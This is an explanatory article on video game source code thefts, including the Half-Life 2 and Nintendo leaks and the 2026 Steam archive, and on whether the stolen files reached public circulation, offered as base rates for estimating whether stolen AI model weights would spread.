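# Video game source code leaks and whether the stolen code reached the public

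## What is taken in a game source code theft, and when does it count as public?

In a video game source code theft, someone copies a company's source code for a game or online service without authorization, usually along with much other material. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write, which a compiler turns into instructions that a console or PC can run. Companies sell the compiled version and mostly treat the source code as a trade secret. Thieves have been taking it since at least 2003. Some of the stolen code became available for anyone to download, some passed between small groups of people, and some has never surfaced.

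Five thefts are documented well enough to follow closely. In 2003 an intruder copied the source code of *Half-Life 2* from its American developer, Valve, which confirmed within a day that the code then online was genuine (Willison, 2003, *Outlook not so good*). Intruders took files from Nintendo, the Japanese console maker, in 2018, but the files came out in large numbers only in 2020. In February 2021 CD Projekt, the Polish studio behind the *Witcher* games and *Cyberpunk 2077*, announced a theft and published the ransom note (Meyer, 2021, *Cyberpunk 2077 maker refuses to play ransomware attacker’s game*). Later that year someone put the source code of Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, online for free. In 2022 dozens of images and clips of the unfinished *Grand Theft Auto 6* (GTA 6) came out after a break-in at Rockstar Games, a leak that tbreak attributes to the hacking group Lapsus$.

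Past thefts of game source code can also help people who study AI security estimate whether the stolen weights of a leading AI model would soon reach everyone or stay with the thief. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up most of a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Like source code, they are files that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. One place to start the estimate is a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a given way. If six of ten comparable thefts had ended with the files open to everyone, the estimate would start at 60 percent and change with the details of the new case. Classifying the past cases is harder than it looks, and the base rate depends heavily on how one does it.

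### What a code store holds

Studios keep their work in a version control system, a central store that records every change. Epic Games' *Using Perforce as Source Control for Unreal Engine*, a guide for studios that build on Epic's game-making software, describes one such system, Perforce. Workers download the latest files to their own machines, edit them and submit the changes to a server, which keeps the history so that the team can return any file to an earlier version. Besides source code, the server stores binary asset files, which hold a game's levels and other content and can't be read as text. Most of what the Unreal editor works with is in this form. A team may also store compiled programs so that artists don't have to compile them.

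What "the source code" includes can therefore vary widely between thefts. A thief who copies a whole server may get years of old versions and unreleased projects, while a copy of one employee's machine may hold only the latest version of one game. In a note left at CD Projekt, reprinted in MCV's *CD Projekt hacked*, the thieves claimed to have "FULL copies" of the code for several games from the company's Perforce server. CD Projekt neither confirmed nor denied the list, according to Kaspersky's *Cyberpunk 2021*, so the only public list of what was taken came from the thieves.

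Different kinds of stolen files let a stranger do different things. Someone with the source code can read how a game detects cheating and look for a way around it. VGC's *Riot says League of Legends source code has been stolen* quotes a warning from Riot Games, whose code for *League of Legends* thieves took and held for ransom, that any exposure of source code can make new cheats more likely. An online game also has a server program that players never receive. Criminals can use stolen server code to run a pirate server, which is an unofficial copy of the service. Kaspersky's *Winnti. More than just a game*, a study of a hacking group that spent years inside game companies, lists this among the ways the group could make money.

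A build is a compiled version of a game that can run but does not contain the source code. Anyone with a complete build and the right hardware can play the game, perhaps before it goes on sale. The build must be complete because a modern game consists of an executable, which is the program file that starts the game, and a large set of data files that cannot run without it.

Art files let outsiders copy a character or a building from one game into a home-made modification of another. GamingOnLinux's *Valve suffers a huge leak from various games* (2023) reported that a large collection of Valve's files leaked in January 2023, with content from *Portal*, *Counter-Strike: Source* and other games. PC Gamer's *Biggest leak in Valve's history includes pretty much everything from Half-Life 2* explains that these were assets bundled for outside partners, and that Valve would have removed anything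 especially sensitive first, although the headline could lead a reader to expect source code.

Signing keys are small and easy to overlook, and they may be stored outside the source code repository. A company signs software with its key to identify the software as its own, and Windows uses a matching certificate to check the signature. Anyone with a stolen key can make malware look like the company's software. This happened after Lapsus$ posted files from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that the files included two expired certificates, which still worked because Windows accepts expired certificates for drivers. Game companies have had the same problem. Kaspersky's researchers found malware with the valid signature of KOG, a South Korean game company, on one publisher's update server.

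Footage is the weakest of these because viewers can only watch it. It can still be evidence of what the thief has. In a GTA 6 clip released in 2026 by a leaker called CyberLeek, a character shoots the word "LEEK" into a wall. tbreak inferred from this that the leaker had a working build and was not just passing on old recordings, but the clip did not give anyone else access to that build.

### The outcomes, and a test for "public"

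A holder is anyone who has a copy of the stolen files and could post it. This includes the original thief, a buyer, a friend who was given a copy, and anyone who downloaded the files while they were briefly online. Whether the code becomes public depends on what the holders do with their copies.

| Outcome | What happens to the files | Circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Posted openly in full | A holder puts the whole collection where anyone can download it | Public |
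| Posted in part | A holder posts some files and keeps the rest | Public, for the posted files only |
| Traded privately | Holders pass copies to people they know or deal with | Private |
| Reportedly sold | Someone says that a buyer paid, and the files stay out of sight | Private, if the sale took place |
| Withheld | A thief or buyer keeps the files, and no posting has come to light | None known |

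Private circulation is copying among a limited group of people who know or pay each other. Stolen files are in public circulation when anyone can find and download them from an open link without contacts in the business, an invitation or payment. Screenshots of a folder do not count as public circulation, since they do not contain the files themselves, and neither does an advertisement for stolen code, however many people can read it.

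Files offered as a leaked game may be fake. When CyberLeek's early clips were circulating, other people offered supposed downloads of the game that spread malware, according to the headline of TechSpot's *GTA 6 leaker may have access to a playable build*. A search at that point would have found many links but, as far as anyone has shown, no game. The best evidence that files are genuine comes from the owner, in a statement or a court filing. Konami, the Japanese publisher of *Metal Gear Solid 2*, made such a filing in June 2026. According to Parrish (2026), in *Konami Sues To Find Metal Gear Solid 2 Source Code Leakers*, its complaint in a California court described the posted files as unauthorized copies of its source code, together with unpublished assets and internal development materials. The files also included an unreleased version for the Nintendo Wii.

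Konami got the websites to remove the material. The leak still counts as public, even if the files become hard to find, because anyone who downloaded them before the removal can post them again.

The label "in full" is also hard to apply, because outsiders seldom know how much the thief took. The Nvidia posting came to 20 GB, about 2 percent of the 1 TB the thieves claimed to have taken. The size of a collection is also a poor guide to its contents. The *Half-Life 2* source code came to about 100 MB by Willison's account, far less than a modern game's art files. Whether source code became public therefore depends on whether the posted part includes it.

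Holders sometimes publish a stolen collection in pieces, keeping back the rest as a threat or to raise money. This is called a staged release, and CyberLeek's handling of GTA 6 is a recent example. In October 2026 the leaker posted about 25 minutes of footage and promised a playable build once the leaker's own cryptocurrency reached a market value of $30 million, according to Cluley in *GTA 6 leaker threatens to release full playable version of game*. In November, with the game already on sale, CyberLeek uploaded an Xbox build without its executable. Parreno (2026) reported in *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's XBOX Build* that CyberLeek promised the missing file on November 23, or sooner if the coin reached $15 million. On November 24, Shaw (2026) reported in *Cyberleek Releases GTA 6 Xbox Build File* that the executable was out. If that report is right, the build went from withheld to nearly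 complete in six weeks. These reports describe only footage and a build, which does not contain the source code.

### How the files travel

People who post stolen code mostly use a few channels, often in combination. A torrent is a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads them also passes pieces to others, so there is no single server to switch off. Torrents suit large collections, and CyberLeek used one for the Xbox build. An imageboard is a discussion site where people post pictures and text, usually without an account. The best known is 4chan, which allows anonymous posting. Imageboard posts about leaked code often contain only a link to the files, which are on a separate file-hosting service. The Konami complaint names 4chan and two file hosts as places that held the code or links to it.

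Chat servers, such as those on Discord, are group chat rooms. Some are open to anyone with a public link and others are invitation-only, so whether a file shared in one is circulating publicly depends on who can join. Members of criminal forums trade stolen data and access to hacked systems. Outsiders can sometimes read the offers, but they may need to pay or have a reputation to get what is offered.

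### Why "leaked", "stolen" and "sold" do not settle it

Reporters use "leaked" for almost any unplanned appearance of company material, even when nobody stole it. In August 2026 someone uploaded 12 terabytes of old data from Steam, Valve's game store, as a torrent. TechSpot's *A massive Valve leak just exposed 12TB of old Steam data* cites an enthusiast who follows Valve closely and says the data came from servers that anyone could reach without hacking. Early rumors had described a sophisticated cyberattack that exposed private source code, according to Notebookcheck's *Massive 12TB Valve leak just exposed a decade of gaming history*. The files did circulate publicly, but if the enthusiast is right, the case does not belong in a count of thefts.

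It can also be unclear when leaked code became public. In April 2020, source code for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and *Team Fortress 2* began to circulate widely, and many players took it for a new breach. Valve said it believed the *Counter-Strike* files were a repost of a limited set of engine code that it had given to partners in late 2017 and that had first leaked in 2018. Engadget's *Valve* (2020) adds that the code had been available before and that the new leak spread it much wider. A count based on headlines would therefore record the same files as two leaks. Whether the code was already public in 2018 depends on whether a stranger could have found it between then and 2020, which Valve's statement doesn't make clear.

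Even careful outlets can describe the same upload in ways that imply different outcomes. When the GTA 6 build appeared, VGC's headline, *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026), presented the release as a claim. A day later, Velasco's *GTA 6 Leaker Drops Full Xbox Build Minus One File* (2026) described a full build missing one file, while Parreno reported a developer's claim that other files were missing too. Only someone who downloads and tests the files can tell which account is right.

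Source code can be stolen without becoming public. Kaspersky's researchers judged that the Winnti group had infected at least 35 companies, and they suggest that stolen game code could be used to find flaws and run pirate servers. In 2020 American prosecutors announced charges over intrusions that security researchers track under the name Winnti, among others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* alleges that source code and signing certificates were stolen in a campaign against more than 100 companies, including game companies, and that game currency obtained by hacking was sold on the side. The defendants are presumed innocent. Neither Kaspersky nor the prosecutors describe anyone posting the code. That makes sense, because such thieves profit for as long as the game stays popular and the owner doesn't notice the theft.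 A count based on famous leaks will therefore miss these thefts.

"Sold" is the hardest of the three to check, because outsiders may see no trace of a completed sale. A seller can invent a buyer, and a real buyer has good reason to keep quiet. Certificates stolen by Winnti, for example, turned up in attacks on South Korean social networks and on Tibetan and Uyghur activists. Other hackers apparently carried out these attacks, so copies had very likely changed hands, but Kaspersky's researchers could not tell whether Winnti had sold the certificates on a black market or simply had close contacts with the people who used them.

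## How did the stolen Half-Life 2 code reach the public in 2003?

The source code of *Half-Life 2* appeared on the open internet about two weeks after a thief copied it from Valve. Valve had unveiled the game, the sequel to the hugely popular 1998 shooter *Half-Life*, at the E3 trade show in 2003 and promised to release it that September. Axel Gembe, a young German hacker who loved the first game, wanted to learn things about the sequel that nobody else knew. He admits breaking into Valve's network and taking the code, but says someone else put it online.

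### From Valve's network to the open internet

Most of the dates come from a forum post about the break-in that Gabe Newell, Valve's co-founder, wrote after the code was out. Kotaku's *That Time A German Hacker Leaked Half-Life 2's Source Code* reprints it. Someone had been reading Newell's email since about September 11, 2003, which Valve worked out by comparing its mail server traffic with his travel schedule. Then his computer began to malfunction. He found no virus, wiped the hard drive and reinstalled everything, but for another week someone still seemed to be using his webmail. Around September 19, someone copied the game's source tree, the folders containing its source code. Valve also found software on several machines that recorded keystrokes. It was apparently customized for this attack, and ordinary virus scanners missed it.

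The break-in may have started before September 11, the date of the first trace Valve noticed. Newell guessed that the recording software got in through a flaw in Microsoft's email program. Gembe later gave a different account to the writer Simon Parkin, whose book *Death by Video Game* includes an interview with him. As eTeknix's *Hacker Apologises for 2003's Half-Life 2 Leak* retells it, he came across a poorly protected web server and cracked its passwords. If so, he could have been inside the network for some time before anything went wrong on Newell's computer.

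Gembe told Parkin that getting the code was easy but that the game would not run on his machine. He changed some of the code until it ran in a basic form, but he did not find it much fun. He also said that he had only the "trunk", the main line of development, and that Valve kept so many branches, or parallel versions, that he could not begin to check them all.

The copy did not become public for almost two weeks. GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 source leaked*, written on the day of Newell's post, dates the first reports to late the previous day. Rainier (2003) reprinted the post in *'Half-Life 2'* by the afternoon of October 2, Pacific time. The code therefore probably surfaced late on October 1 in the United States, when it was already October 2 in Europe, which may be why later accounts give both dates.

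Newell confirmed that the posted code was real and asked players to help trace it, suggesting they start with the records of IRC, a network of text chat rooms. Rainier asked readers who saw the code available for download to ignore it or tell Valve where it was so the company could have it removed. The code was real and strangers could evidently find it, so it was in public circulation by October 2 at the latest.

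A playable version of the unfinished game followed within days. Someone may have held it back on purpose, or it may have taken time to get working, as it had for Gembe. Combine OverWiki's *Development of Half-Life 2*, a page in a fan-written encyclopedia, lists source code, about 1,300 maps and a playable game among the stolen material. Techgage's *The Story Behind the Half-Life 2 Source Code Leak* calls the leaked game incomplete and broken, but says fans who had waited years for the sequel could hardly resist downloading it.

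### What happened to the game and to Gembe

*Half-Life 2* was already late when its code was posted. According to CBR, an entertainment news site, Valve announced on September 23, about a week before the leak, that the game would miss its September 30 release date. Yet Reuters' *Arrests made in 'Half-Life' game hacking case* (2004) refers to an announcement by Valve in the fall of 2003 that the break-in would delay the game. Both reports can be right if the theft lengthened the existing delay. The game came out on November 16, 2004, more than 13 months after the original date.

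It is hard to say how much of those 13 months to blame on the leak. CBR reports that it badly hurt morale, but the developers were under other strains too. MSDN Blogs' *The Final Hours of Half-Life 2* (2004), a short summary of a GameSpot feature, mentions workdays of more than 20 hours and a lawsuit between Valve and its publisher, Vivendi.

Valve said that the leak did it great financial harm. Techgage's writer doubts that it hurt sales at all, since the finished game sold extremely well and won more than 100 Game of the Year awards, and few people would judge it by a broken early version. That is a fair point about sales, but a studio must pay its staff during a delay even if every customer waits. Valve would also have had to pay for any code it rewrote to stop cheaters from exploiting the leak. Any estimate of the damage therefore depends on how much of the delay one attributes to the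 leak, and Valve had announced a delay before the leak.

According to CBR, neither the fans nor the FBI had found a lead on the thief after several months, and Newell was losing hope. In February 2004, Gembe emailed him, saying he was sorry and wanted Valve to know who had done it. In a separate email, he asked for a job. Newell pretended to be interested in hiring him for Valve's security team and arranged an interview, in which Gembe confessed to the break-in. The plan was to fly him to the United States, where the FBI would arrest him on landing.

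German police arrested him first, in May 2004, in his home town of Schönau im Schwarzwald. Bradford (2011) writes in *Half Life 2 hacker still remorseful over role in 2003 leak* that they woke him at gunpoint and held him for two weeks. He admitted the break-in, and a court sentenced him to two years' probation.

In June 2004 Valve gave a rather different account of the search. HeraldNet's *Arrests made in game code theft* (2004) quotes a statement in which Newell said the gaming community had tracked down those involved within a few days. Players had sent in thousands of tips. This is hard to reconcile with months without leads. Perhaps the tips produced names but no proof, and the police needed Gembe's confession before they could act.

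### Did someone else post the code?

Gembe told Parkin that he had given a copy to one other person, partly to show off, and that this person broke a promise to keep it to himself. According to Bradford, "a friend" leaked the code to torrent sites. If Gembe is telling the truth, he wanted the code to stay private but lost control of it as soon as he shared it; otherwise, he published it himself.

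The outcome in court fits Gembe's story but does not prove it. eTeknix writes that the court found him not responsible for the code becoming public. Kotaku says only that nobody ever proved he had uploaded it. Kotaku's version is safer, because a court can convict someone of a break-in without deciding who later published the files.

Some evidence suggests that other people were involved. TechSpot's *Arrests made on HL2 source code theft* (2004) reported arrests in several countries over the break-in, the theft and the release of the code. This suggests that the police suspected more than one person, as one would expect if Gembe had passed the code on. But the authorities said almost nothing about the arrests. GameSpot's *Valve announces Half-Life 2 code theft arrests* reported that an FBI spokesman in Seattle confirmed there had been arrests but declined to say how many were in the United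 States or where. Valve referred questions to the FBI, according to TechNewsWorld. Kotaku, eTeknix and Bradford write only about Gembe, and none of them identifies the person who supposedly posted the code.

The FBI had also looked elsewhere before Gembe came forward. Smith (2004), in *FBI raids hacker home in search of stolen Half-Life 2 code*, relays a San Francisco resident's blog post saying that agents had searched his home for the code that January. A search shows only that the agents thought they might find something. Rainier mentions the owner of a *Half-Life 2* fan site who had obtained confidential information by posing as someone else in emails to a Valve employee. The transcript is dated September 27, between the theft and the leak. Rainier does not connect this man to the stolen code, but the report does show that Gembe was not the only person getting secrets out of Valve that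 month.

Gembe's interviews are probably a single interview reported twice, so they support each other less than they seem to. Bradford summarized an interview Gembe gave to the games site Eurogamer in 2011, and about five years later eTeknix summarized Parkin's book. Several of Gembe's remarks are almost identical in both accounts, including his apology to Newell and his promise to keep buying Valve's games, so the book very likely reuses the earlier interview.

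It is unclear whether his denial that he posted the code is true. He volunteered a confession when, by CBR's account, Valve had no idea who he was, which makes him more believable. But he had good reason to deny the posting, since it did much of the damage. His past doesn't settle the question either. He had written malicious software that stole the license keys of games he could not afford, and he was indicted in the United States over attacks on two businesses, according to Kotaku Australia. According to Eurogamer, as quoted in Kotaku, he hoped to gain status among fellow fans by offering them inside information. Someone with that motive might well show the code to a friend, and might also post it for everyone, though an anonymous post would have earned him little credit.

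The timing also weakly supports Gembe's account. He could have published the code on September 19, but it stayed private for nearly two weeks. However, he needed time to get the game running, so the delay does not show that he meant to keep the code to himself. His story is plausible, and the arrests in several countries make it somewhat more so. Gembe is the only source for the promise of secrecy and for the claim that he gave the code to just one person.

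### The code Valve shared with other companies

Valve's source code leaked again in April 2020, this time without a break-in. The *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and *Team Fortress 2* code came from copies that Valve itself had handed out. On the day of the leak, AleksandarK wrote in *Source Code of CS* that Valve had given the 2017 and 2018 versions of both games' code to all licensees of its Source engine, the companies allowed to build games on the same software as Valve's own. Someone among them, he wrote, had then leaked it. Valve had not yet replied, and its later statement described a more limited set of engine code.

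Whichever version is closer to the truth, the 2020 leak resembles Gembe's story in that someone trusted with a copy let it out. It differs in that the first people to hold the code had Valve's permission. AleksandarK still calls the leak a theft, which is reasonable, since permission to use code doesn't include permission to publish it. But a count of break-ins should leave this case out, because it isn't evidence of what people who break in do with the files they steal.

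Readers commenting on AleksandarK's report disagreed about how much the code would help cheaters, which had also been the main worry in 2003. One pointed out that Valve's server receives each player's inputs and calculates what happens in the game, so a cheater who has read the code still can't simply change the result. Cheats that let players see through walls already existed, and they change only what appears on the cheater's own screen. Another reader replied that a competent programmer could search the code for bugs to exploit. Both points are reasonable, and the second would also apply to any flaws that had remained unfixed since 2017.

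Other stolen Valve code may have taken much longer to reach the public. Gameranx reported in 2012 that a Russian underground forum had links to the 2007 version of the Source engine's code, and that someone who obtained a sample had confirmed it was real. The site connected the code to a Dutch student who had broken into Valve about five years earlier and whose known thefts included customers' credit card details. If that connection is right, the code stayed out of view for about five years, but the connection appears to be Gameranx's own inference, and the code could have come from somewhere else.

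### Did the 2026 Steam archive contain source code?

The 12-terabyte archive that appeared on August 29, 2026 is far larger than the *Half-Life 2* leak, but it seems to be a leak of builds. It came from Steam2, the system that Valve used from 2003 to 2013 to deliver games through Steam. Steam2 stored files in "depots", which are packages for download. Gizmodo's *A Massive Steam Leak Has Unearthed Thousands of Lost Game Builds* (2026) reports that a list of the depots' titles has 10,876 lines. One depot names 2,700 different games and appears to be a collection of trailers.

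Fans looked first at Valve's own games. Parker (2026), in *Everything Discovered In The 13TB Steam Leak So Far*, describes at least two early versions of *Portal 2*, from 2009 and 2010. The later one has working forms of features that Valve dropped, such as a sticky gel and a slow-motion effect. Fans also found a weapon model that they link to a canceled *Half-Life 2* episode, but there was no playable *Half-Life 3*. The archive also contained other companies' unreleased work. GosuGamers' *12TB Steam "teraleak" includes hundreds of game depots* mentions prototypes of *Mafia 2* and *Grand Theft Auto 3*. Some of the builds may not run, and Gizmodo notes that a preservation group had already removed a few titles from its list because necessary files were missing.

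The claim that nobody hacked Valve to get the archive is less certain than many headlines suggest, because it rests mainly on a few enthusiasts. HotHardware's *Decades of Lost Valve Games Uncovered in Massive 12TB Steam Leak* states it as fact, but VGC's *More than 12 TB of Steam games and unreleased betas from 2003-2013* (2026) attributes it to Scolcer, a fan account that follows Valve. Another such account, Gabe Follower, wrote that he had verified it. These enthusiasts know Valve's systems and may well be right. However, Gizmodo could not confirm the claim and asked Valve, and GosuGamers reported that Valve had made no public comment, whereas Newell confirmed the 2003 leak.

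It is also unclear how long people had held the files. The archive contains a note with good wishes for "all hoarders who had stuff from this collection". GosuGamers takes this to suggest that collectors had kept some of the material privately for years. TechSpot reports that the alleged uploader said in a Discord group for Valve fans that assembling the archive had taken a lot of work, which should not go to waste. If collectors did hold parts of it before 2013, the files circulated privately for more than a decade before anyone posted the whole set.

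None of these reports lists any source code. Chen (2026), in *A decade's worth of Steam files totaling more than 12TB has leaked*, describes beta builds and finished games, and PC Gamer's *A massive cache of Valve data has reportedly leaked online* describes builds and assets. The absence of source code is expected, because a delivery system like Steam2 holds what players and testers need to run a game, which doesn't include source code. These lists don't support the early rumor of exposed source code that Notebookcheck mentioned.

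The lists are incomplete, though. These reports all date from the first days after the leak, when fans were still cataloging the files, and a depot's title does not show everything inside it. A developer could have accidentally uploaded source code with a build. Without a confirmed find of source code, the archive should be classified as a public leak of builds and game assets.

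## Why did Nintendo's stolen files appear in 2020, two years after they were taken?

For most of those two years, collectors held the files and preferred to keep them private. Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, broke into Nintendo's network in March 2018 and shared some of what he found with other fans of old Pokémon games. A few things leaked in 2018 and 2019, and the collectors fell out with one another. In the spring of 2020, unidentified people began posting whole archives on 4chan. Clark admitted the break-in in court, and one recipient has described how he shared the files, but the link between that group and the 2020 posters is an inference.

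### What the court established

Clark was already on bail when he broke into Nintendo's network. In January 2017 he had broken into a Microsoft server and taken nearly 43,000 files connected with unreleased versions of Windows, according to Game Informer's *Hacker Steals 43,000 Files From Microsoft And Nintendo, Narrowly Avoids Prison* (2019). The headline attributes the files to both companies, but the article makes clear that they were Microsoft's. Police arrested him in June 2017. Nintendo Life's *Security researcher avoids prison after hacking into Nintendo's network* (2019) reports that his bail did not restrict his use of computers. He had access to Nintendo's network from March to May 2018 and took 2,365 logins.

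In March 2019 Clark pleaded guilty in London to hacking into both companies and taking files. The judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, suspended for 18 months. Neowin's *A security researcher has been sentenced for hacking into Nintendo* reports that the judge thought prison would be disproportionately harsh, given Clark's autism, face blindness and guilty plea.

The court case does not show which Nintendo files Clark took. Nintendo mentioned only the logins and access to data on games in development, according to VGDensetsu's *Gigaleak, preservation, emulation and content distribution*, a long essay by a game historian. The best evidence connecting Clark to the archives posted later is their dates. RGDWiki's *Zammis Clark Breach*, a fan-written history of the leaks, notes that every folder in one set from September 2020 was last modified on March 13, 2018. The newest item the page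 lists is a build of *Pokémon Sword* from May 25, 2018. Both dates fall within the months when Clark had access. Anyone can alter a file's date, but a poster would have had no obvious reason to do so.

### From Clark to the collectors

The earliest releases were small. According to RGDWiki, in April 2018 Clark released development tools and games for the iQue Player, a version of the Nintendo 64 sold in China. In late May, someone posted a link to two playable demos of *Pokémon Gold* and *Silver* in the Discord server of pret, a group that reconstructs the source code of Pokémon games from the finished cartridges. Nintendo had shown the demos at its Space World trade fair in 1997. The link stopped working after 20 downloads. RGDWiki names Clark as the poster, but iimarckus (2018), a programmer who joined the effort to study the demos and wrote about it days later, knew only that the link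 came from someone anonymous.

According to iimarckus, some of those who had the demos set up a private chat group to examine and translate them before telling anyone else. They wanted The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about unused game content, to break the story before the gaming news sites, which iimarckus called parasites. They gave themselves a month at most and expected a leak sooner. Five days later, on May 31, someone, probably one of the original downloaders, put the *Gold* demo on 4chan. The demos were builds, so no source code had come out yet.

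According to RGDWiki, Clark told the private group what else he had and sent files to several people for safekeeping. One of them used the name Ganix. In a December 2019 interview summarized by VGDensetsu, Ganix said that all the leaked Pokémon material came from a March 2018 break-in by someone called "Wack0", who had shared files with him. VGDensetsu identifies Wack0 as Clark based on a 2015 letter addressed to him by a software company. This part of the files' path depends on Ganix's word, but he had little to gain by inventing a story in which he accepted stolen files.

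Ganix's copies then leaked in small amounts. In the summer of 2018, a supposed collector offered unused art from the first Pokémon games to Helix Chamber, a small group of fans who research the series. Dr Lava writes in *Controversy Explained* (2019) that the group tested the collector by asking about a creature that, as far as they knew, only they had seen, and the collector answered correctly. Helix Chamber published the art in February 2019. Hours earlier, iimarckus had obtained the files by asking around (*prergby assets*, 2019). RGDWiki identifies the collector as Ganix, while a later update by Dr Lava says the source was the hacker himself, which is probably a simplification.

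The next leak came on December 19, 2019, when a 4chan user posted a link to Ganix's web page, which held hundreds of early drawings for *Pokémon Diamond* and *Pearl*. VGDensetsu says that Ganix decided to leak them, betraying Clark's trust. But Ganix told Dr Lava at the time that he had given the address to a few friends for their opinion and did not know who had passed it on (*Gen 4 Beta Leak*, 2019). Within a day, 4chan users had worked out who he was and he had taken the page down, but many fans had already saved the drawings.

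Ganix's statements call for some caution. He first said an anonymous person had sent him the drawings, then admitted a week later that they came from a hack of Nintendo. He also wrote on a fan forum, "I have nothing else in my possession". In May 2020, another member noted in Glitch City Laboratories' *Clarification on Recent Events* (2020) that someone with the same display name had just been posting screenshots of unseen Pokémon builds, and asked why he had lied. The archived thread contains no answer.

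By then the 4chan releases had begun. According to RGDWiki, someone posted everything that the Space World group still had from Ganix in March 2020. RGDWiki attributes most of the later releases to an "unknown group". A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Nintendo data leak* (2020) wrote that Clark never posted on 4chan and that the files came from his friends, or from people his friends had sent them to. This is plausible, but it doesn't independently confirm RGDWiki's account, because the contributor also helps write RGDWiki's pages on the leaks.

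### What came out in 2020 and 2021

The table lists the main releases, following RGDWiki up to October 2020. Most of them mixed source code with other material.

| Date | Source code | Builds, documents and art |
|---|---|---|
| April 12–25, 2020 | *Pokémon Blue*, *Yellow*, *Gold*, *Silver* and *Crystal* | Test builds, including a 1999 demo |
| May 2, 2020 (about 3.5 GB) | Wii system software; iQue Player software and chip designs; Nintendo 64 tools | Technical documents |
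| May 19–24, 2020 | *Pokémon Ruby*, *Sapphire*, *FireRed*, *LeafGreen*, *Diamond* and *Pearl*; Nintendo 3DS software | 3DS documents; a test build of *Pokémon X* and *Y* |
| July 24, 2020, the "gigaleak" (about 3 GB) | Several Super Nintendo games; the full history of *Diamond* and *Pearl* | Prototypes, artwork, master copies of old games |
| July 26, 2020 | Parts of *Super Mario 64* and other Nintendo 64 games | Unused game data |
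| September 2–9, 2020 | *Pokémon Emerald* and *Platinum*; Wii hardware designs | Master copies of Game Boy games; Wii documents |
| October 17–22, 2020 | *Pokémon Sun* and *Moon*; more Wii system software | Factory and repair tools; test builds of *Pokémon Sword* |
| December 2020 | Start-up code for the Switch console | Early Switch designs and development tools |
| July 2021 | A Wii repair program; a canceled iQue console | Pokémon builds, a manager's old emails, controller designs |

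The July 2021 set is the last well-documented release from this collection. The link between the last two sets and Clark's break-in is less certain, although fans generally count them with the rest.

The May archive came out twice. Retro Reversing's *BroadOn Archive* (2020) explains that each file in the first upload was stored in a format that keeps its past versions, so people needed extra software to read the code. Someone then uploaded a version that was easier to browse but lacked this history. Not all of the archive was new. It held the final version of some internal Nintendo 64 tools, but an earlier version had been circulating since another leak in 1999.

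Nintendo did not answer press questions about whether the July files were genuine. But Dylan Cuthbert, a programmer who worked on *Star Fox 2*, recognized one of the tools, and VGDensetsu found that many of the discarded ideas matched what Nintendo's developers had said in old interviews. By June 2022, Nintendo had told shareholders about the security measures it had taken, and *Nintendo Game Leak Forced the Company to Tighten Security* (McDonald, 2022) connects those measures to the leak.

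### Did the files come from BroadOn?

Early reports named a different victim, BroadOn, an American company that wrote software for both the iQue Player and the Wii. Its founder had also set up iQue with Nintendo. GameSpot's *Nintendo Wii Source Code, Internal Documents, More Allegedly Leaked* reported that the May files had come from BroadOn's servers, but Hypebeast's *Wii, Nintendo 64 and GameCube Source Codes Leaked Online* attributes that claim to the 4chan user who posted the files.

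The contents do suggest that BroadOn wrote much of the code, since the May archive consisted largely of two BroadOn collections. VGDensetsu took the BroadOn and iQue files as a sign that the hacker had been on BroadOn's servers. But a company's code can be stored on someone else's machine, particularly when the company wrote it for a client. The contributor on Wikipedia's talk page says, without giving a source, that nobody hacked BroadOn and that Clark copied backups of its data from Nintendo of Europe.

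That explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. Clark pleaded guilty to breaking into Nintendo. The May archive contains three large bundles in a format commonly used for backups, although an intruder might have used it too. The later releases also include source code for *Pokémon Sun* and *Moon* with changes from 2014 to 2017, which a Wii contractor is unlikely to have had. N64 Squid's *N64, Gamecube and Wii source code leak* tries to reconcile the two versions by saying that BroadOn ran the Nintendo servers Clark entered, but it calls its account of the files' origin speculation. On balance, the files probably included BroadOn's work but came from Nintendo's network.

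### Two terabytes taken, a few gigabytes posted

In May 2020 several outlets reported that more than 2 terabytes of Nintendo data had leaked. The Register's *Mama mia! Nintendo in need of a plumber after leak sprays N64* (2020) stated this as fact, while Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo has reportedly suffered a significant legacy console leak* wrote "allegedly". The three bundles that Retro Reversing lists total about 3.5 GB, less than 0.2 percent of 2 terabytes. The 2-terabyte figure probably describes what the thief was said to have taken. RGDWiki likewise gives 2.5 terabytes as the rumored size of the whole theft, and the Wikipedia contributor traces the rumor to 4chan.

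The July gigaleak brings the total to about 6.5 GB, or a third of 1 percent of the rumored 2 terabytes. The other releases would raise that, but they would have to be enormous to come close. If the rumor is even roughly right, most of the collection has never been posted.

Some of the files stolen from Nintendo were released and others were withheld. In April 2020, anyone could download the code of *Pokémon Gold*, but the code of *Pokémon Sun* was still in private hands. A table with one outcome per theft would have to list this one as public, which is true but leaves out most of what happened to the files.

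We know less about what the holders still have. RGDWiki's list of Pokémon games whose code had not leaked by late 2020 includes *HeartGold*, *SoulSilver*, *Black*, *White*, *X* and *Y*. Someone may have kept these back, or Clark may never have copied them. The *Sword* builds are clearer evidence that someone withheld files. They date from between December 2017 and May 2018, the game went on sale in November 2019, and the builds reached 4chan in October 2020. Someone apparently held an early version of the next big Pokémon game for about 18 months before its release without posting it, though a leak then would have caused the greatest stir.

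### Quarrels, status and the age of the code

Among these collectors, having a prototype nobody else had seen brought status, which was lost once everyone had a copy. Collectors often posted screenshots to show what they had without releasing it. RGDWiki reports that in April 2020 Ganix posted screenshots of internal menus from several Pokémon games and soon deleted them. Some of the builds shown appeared on 4chan that September. A screenshot of the map editor for *Pokémon Emerald* also circulated before the editor was released with the source code.

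This sort of showing off annoyed people who were not allowed to have the files. When the Space World group's remaining material came out in March 2020, Ganix wrote an angry statement saying the group could not be trusted. The title of the 4chan thread that launched the gigaleak in July included an insult to Ganix, which VGDensetsu thinks referred to his part in the December 2019 leak. The insult is good evidence that the poster disliked him, but it doesn't identify the poster or prove that the quarrel motivated the leak. Someone who already meant to release the files could have added it for fun.

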